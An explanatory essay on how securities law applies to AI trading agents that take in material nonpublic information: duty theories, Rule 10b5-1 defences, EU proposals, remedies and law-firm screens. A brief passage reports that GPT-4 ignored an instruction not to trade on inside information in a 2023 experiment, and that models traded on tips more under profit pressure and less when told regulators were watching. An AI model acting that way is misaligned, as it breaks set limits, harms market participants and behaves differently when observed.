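A case of insider trading requires much more. In general, someone must buy or sell a security on the basis of MNPI, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and with intent to deceive. An agent that keeps its shares in Company A because of the memo hasn't bought or sold anything, so it doesn't commit this offence. Michael and colleagues point out that the bank might still break a confidentiality agreement, since some agreements forbid using deal information for any financial benefit.

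The bank owes a duty to its client, even though the agent itself owes no duty to anyone. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a person can commit insider trading by misusing information in breach of a duty to its source. The defendant, a law firm partner, had traded on a takeover planned by one of the firm's clients, though he hadn't worked on the deal. By the same reasoning, the bank can't escape its duty to the advisory client by letting software place the order.

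The duty is harder to find when an agent obtains a secret by breaking into another company's systems. A court dismissed a case against a hacker who had traded on an unreleased earnings report, because he owed no duty to the company or to the people he traded with, but an appeals court revived it. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* draws on Colesanti's *Accountable AI and Insider Trading* (2025), which describes "legal unpredictability" in the hacking cases that followed. Manabat concludes that the SEC would probably not bring an ordinary insider-trading case over an agent that obtained a secret by hacking and traded on it, but could probably find some other violation of securities law.

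The law is also unsettled where an agent infers a deal from many small facts. Under the "mosaic theory", an analyst may combine public information with nonpublic details that are not material by themselves. A visit to the bank by Company A's lawyers might be such a detail. However, Michael and colleagues add that the information must not carry a restriction that makes trading on it improper, and a bank often learns such details through confidential work for a client. The theory is therefore much easier to apply to inferences from satellite images than to inferences from the bank's own visitor list.

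Courts disagree about what trading "on the basis of" information means. *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, by Axelrod and Engelmyer, traces the split to the 1990s. The federal appeals court in New York required only that the trader knowingly possessed the information. Two others required proof that the trader used it, although one inferred use from possession unless the trader rebutted the inference. In 2000 the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, under which being aware of the information when trading is enough. Some courts have continued to require use, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

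Axelrod and Engelmyer worry that people will use AI to prepare a defence. For example, the trader might hear about the bid over lunch, ask an agent to analyse Company A from public filings, and buy when the agent recommends it.

| What happened | If the law requires use | If awareness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The trader knew of the bid, but the agent that recommended buying had no information about it | She can argue that she relied on the recommendation | The recommendation doesn't help her |
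| The agent had the memo, and reruns show that it made purchases more likely | The reruns are evidence of use | The result depends on whose awareness counts |
| The agent had the memo, and reruns show no difference | The reruns are weak evidence against use | The result still depends on whose awareness counts |

Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look for intent in people rather than in the model. It could examine whether the employees who set up or supervised the agent knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that it could use MNPI improperly. If engineers warned in January that the search index was using old permissions, managers ignored them, and the agent traded on the memo in March, the warning would help the SEC show intent. If nobody had noticed the fault, the insider-trading case would probably fail, but a Section 15(g) case could still succeed because it doesn't require intent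 to deceive.

Instructing an agent not to trade on inside information may not protect the firm either. GPT-4 ignored such an instruction in the 2023 Apollo experiment, which Michael and colleagues cite as a reason to consider additional controls. A bank that relied on an instruction alone would now struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen misuse.

### The defence for firms, and who "decides"

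Large banks almost always hold some MNPI, so an awareness test applied to the whole firm would stop much of their trading. Rule 10b5-1 therefore gives organisations a defence. According to the text in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, the firm must show two things:

1. "The individual making the investment decision" for the firm was not aware of the information.
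2. The firm had reasonable policies, suited to its business, to ensure that the individuals making such decisions would not trade illegally. These can restrict trading, or they can keep the information from those individuals.

A working information barrier between human advisers and traders meets both conditions. The wording is much harder to apply when an agent reads the memo and buys the shares while nobody on the trading desk knows about the bid.

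A bank could argue that the individual is the trader who approved the order or the manager who set up the agent. Neither knew about the deal, so the bank would meet the first condition. Courts would probably resist this reading, because it would let a firm feed secrets into software and have an uninformed employee approve the trades it proposed. The second condition also limits the argument, since a reasonable policy would hardly let a trading agent open deal files.

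On a stricter reading, the agent made the decision, and everything in its context counts as the decision-maker's knowledge. The defence would then fail as soon as the memo entered the context, even if the memo did not affect the decision. A court could also take "individual" literally and hold that no individual made the decision, which might leave the bank without this defence even if its agent had never received the memo.

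No reported case has dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model, so a bank should plan for the stricter treatment. It can give the trading side its own agent instance and have an employee who knows nothing about the deal make the final decision. The bank has to prove its defence, so it also needs a complete record of what that instance read and what the employee saw before approving the order.

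Rule 10b5-1 also provides a defence for trades planned before the trader learned the inside information. The plan may use a "computer program" to set the amount, price and date. A fixed formula that reacts only to market prices could qualify, but an agent that reads new documents every morning fits the defence poorly. Any change to the amount, price or timing ends the old plan and starts a new one. Most traders other than the issuing company must then wait at least 30 days before trading under the new plan. If a vendor's model update changed how the agent traded, the bank might have to adopt a new plan and wait again.

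*Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* (Poelzig and Dittrich, 2025) argues that whoever operates an AI system should count as possessing any inside information the system takes in. EU law presumes that a trader who possessed inside information used it, but companies can rebut this by showing that they had effective barriers and took reasonable precautions against misuse by employees.

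Poelzig and Dittrich propose extending this defence to trading by autonomous AI, for individuals as well as companies, and call it "compliance by design". Under their proposal, which is not established law, a firm with strict data controls and continuous monitoring would not be liable merely because its system traded on inside information on its own. They also consider it virtually impossible to reconstruct an AI's decision well enough to prove that it did not use the inside information. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because a firm that saved the agent's context can rerun the agent without that information, though the result shows only how the agent tends to act.

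### Whether current law is enough

Manabat, writing in May 2026, considers existing law insufficient. No US statute or SEC rule deals specifically with insider trading by AI, and in June 2025 the SEC withdrew proposed rules on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. Manabat mainly argues that the threat of prison, fines and shame deters people but not software. AI systems can also change after release, so a test before launch does little to predict how they will behave a year later.

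Manabat proposes that each firm adopt a written AI policy. It would require human approval of every action an agent chooses, regular audits of whether agents respect internal barriers, and tools that don't train on what staff type into them. Firms would also teach staff not to put agents under pressure. The experiments support that last suggestion, since models traded on inside tips more often when their instructions pushed them towards profit. They also complicate the argument about deterrence, because the same models did so less often when told that regulators were watching.

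A written policy carries a legal risk for staff who ignore it. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, an employee of a drug company learned that Pfizer was buying his employer and bought options in a similar company. The court used his employer's insider-trading policy as evidence that he had a duty not to make the trade. Regulators could use a bank's AI policy against its staff in the same way.

The opposing view is that current duties already cover software. FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers, requires firms to maintain procedures for supervising their trading, and its 2020 report on AI says this duty extends to AI systems. Michael and colleagues also work within the existing rules, and expect firms to face a more direct risk from the duty to have reasonable controls than from insider-trading charges. Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* argues that the law may not need to change but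 the evidence has become harder to obtain. A model trained on customers' orders does not record which order influenced a given trade. The SEC has not yet tested the theory that such training is itself a misuse of MNPI.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because Manabat wants firms to write policies for their agents and Section 15(g) already requires policies suited to a firm's business. A broker that lets agents trade under a policy written only for people would struggle to defend that policy as reasonable. The supervisory rules therefore look adequate, at least for brokers and advisers. The awareness defence most needs clarification, because its wording assumes that a person makes each investment decision.

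Some proposals would shift responsibility to the company that supplies the AI. The FAIRR Act, a US bill, would have treated the provider as having the state of mind that a securities violation requires. Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* objects that this would bypass the need to prove intent. The bill would also misplace responsibility in the Company A example, because the bank decides which folders its agent can open. A provider that mixes several clients' data in one model has a weaker case against being held responsible.

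Company directors could also face claims. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a board that made no effort to monitor a known risk. Manabat notes that such claims rarely survive a motion to dismiss, but thinks the risks of AI are now familiar enough that boards should have some system for monitoring them.

### Remedies that reach automated use

A penalty for past conduct may leave the data and the software unchanged. In 2015 the SEC penalised ITG, a brokerage that Virtu later bought. According to Global Trading's *Virtu comes out swinging against the SEC*, ITG had run an undisclosed trading desk that used customers' confidential information, and it paid $20.3 million. That is about eight times Virtu's penalty, but in ITG's case the SEC did find that the firm had used the data.

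Amazon's commitments to the European Commission, by contrast, directly restrict what its software may do with sellers' data. These restrictions run for five years from December 2022, and an independent trustee monitors them. If Amazon breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover without having to prove a violation of competition law. The Commission accepted the commitments without finding that Amazon had broken the law.

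| Case | Misuse of the data | Main remedy | Restriction on automated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITG, 2015 | The SEC found that a trading desk had used it | $20.3 million payment | The payment itself imposes none |
| Amazon, 2022 | The Commission raised a concern but made no finding | Binding limits on using sellers' data | Explicitly covers automated tools |
| Virtu, 2025 | The SEC did not allege any | $2.5 million and an order to obey Section 15(g) | Only through the general duty to have reasonable controls |

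The Amazon approach is better suited to agents because an outsider can test it. A trustee can inspect which data a pricing tool receives, and can change a seller's figures in a test copy to see whether Amazon's prices move. A monitor can measure much less under an order to maintain reasonable policies. The RealPage settlement goes further by limiting which data may train a model. Both remedies came from competition authorities, but a securities regulator could similarly forbid any trading system from taking deal data, or anything derived from them, as input.

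### Law firms

The rules for American law firms start from a stricter assumption than those for banks. Most states base their professional rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under Model Rule 1.10, a conflict of interest that bars one lawyer from a case generally bars the whole firm, because the rule assumes that colleagues share what they know. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge.

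Model Rule 1.10 makes an exception for a lawyer who brings a conflict from a previous firm. The new firm can screen her, which means she takes no part in the case and receives no share of its fee. The firm must promptly notify the former client in writing, and both the lawyer and a partner must certify on request that the screen is working. Some states do not allow screening without the former client's consent. English courts don't automatically assume that colleagues share secrets, but since the KPMG case a firm has had to show that its barrier leaves no real risk of a leak.

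A shared agent can defeat a screen even when everyone behaves properly. Suppose the screened lawyer asks the firm's agent to organise her old notes, and the agent stores a summary that mentions her former client's lowest acceptable settlement. A colleague on the other side of that case later asks the agent what the client might accept, and the agent answers from the summary. The partner's certificate is then wrong, even though the two lawyers never spoke to each other.

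Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's July 2024 guidance on generative AI, addresses part of this problem. It warns that a tool that learns from what lawyers enter may reveal one client's information to colleagues whom an ethical wall bars from seeing it. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering that client's information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. But the agent in the example never trained on the notes. A firm that asks its vendor only about training would miss the stored summary, so it should also ask about memory and search indexes.

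Manabat suggests buying separate licences for different teams or, if that is too cumbersome, for different levels of seniority. Dividing by seniority would not protect a screen, because two partners on opposite sides of it would share a licence. Separate team licences would work only if the vendor also keeps the teams' documents, search indexes and stored notes apart.
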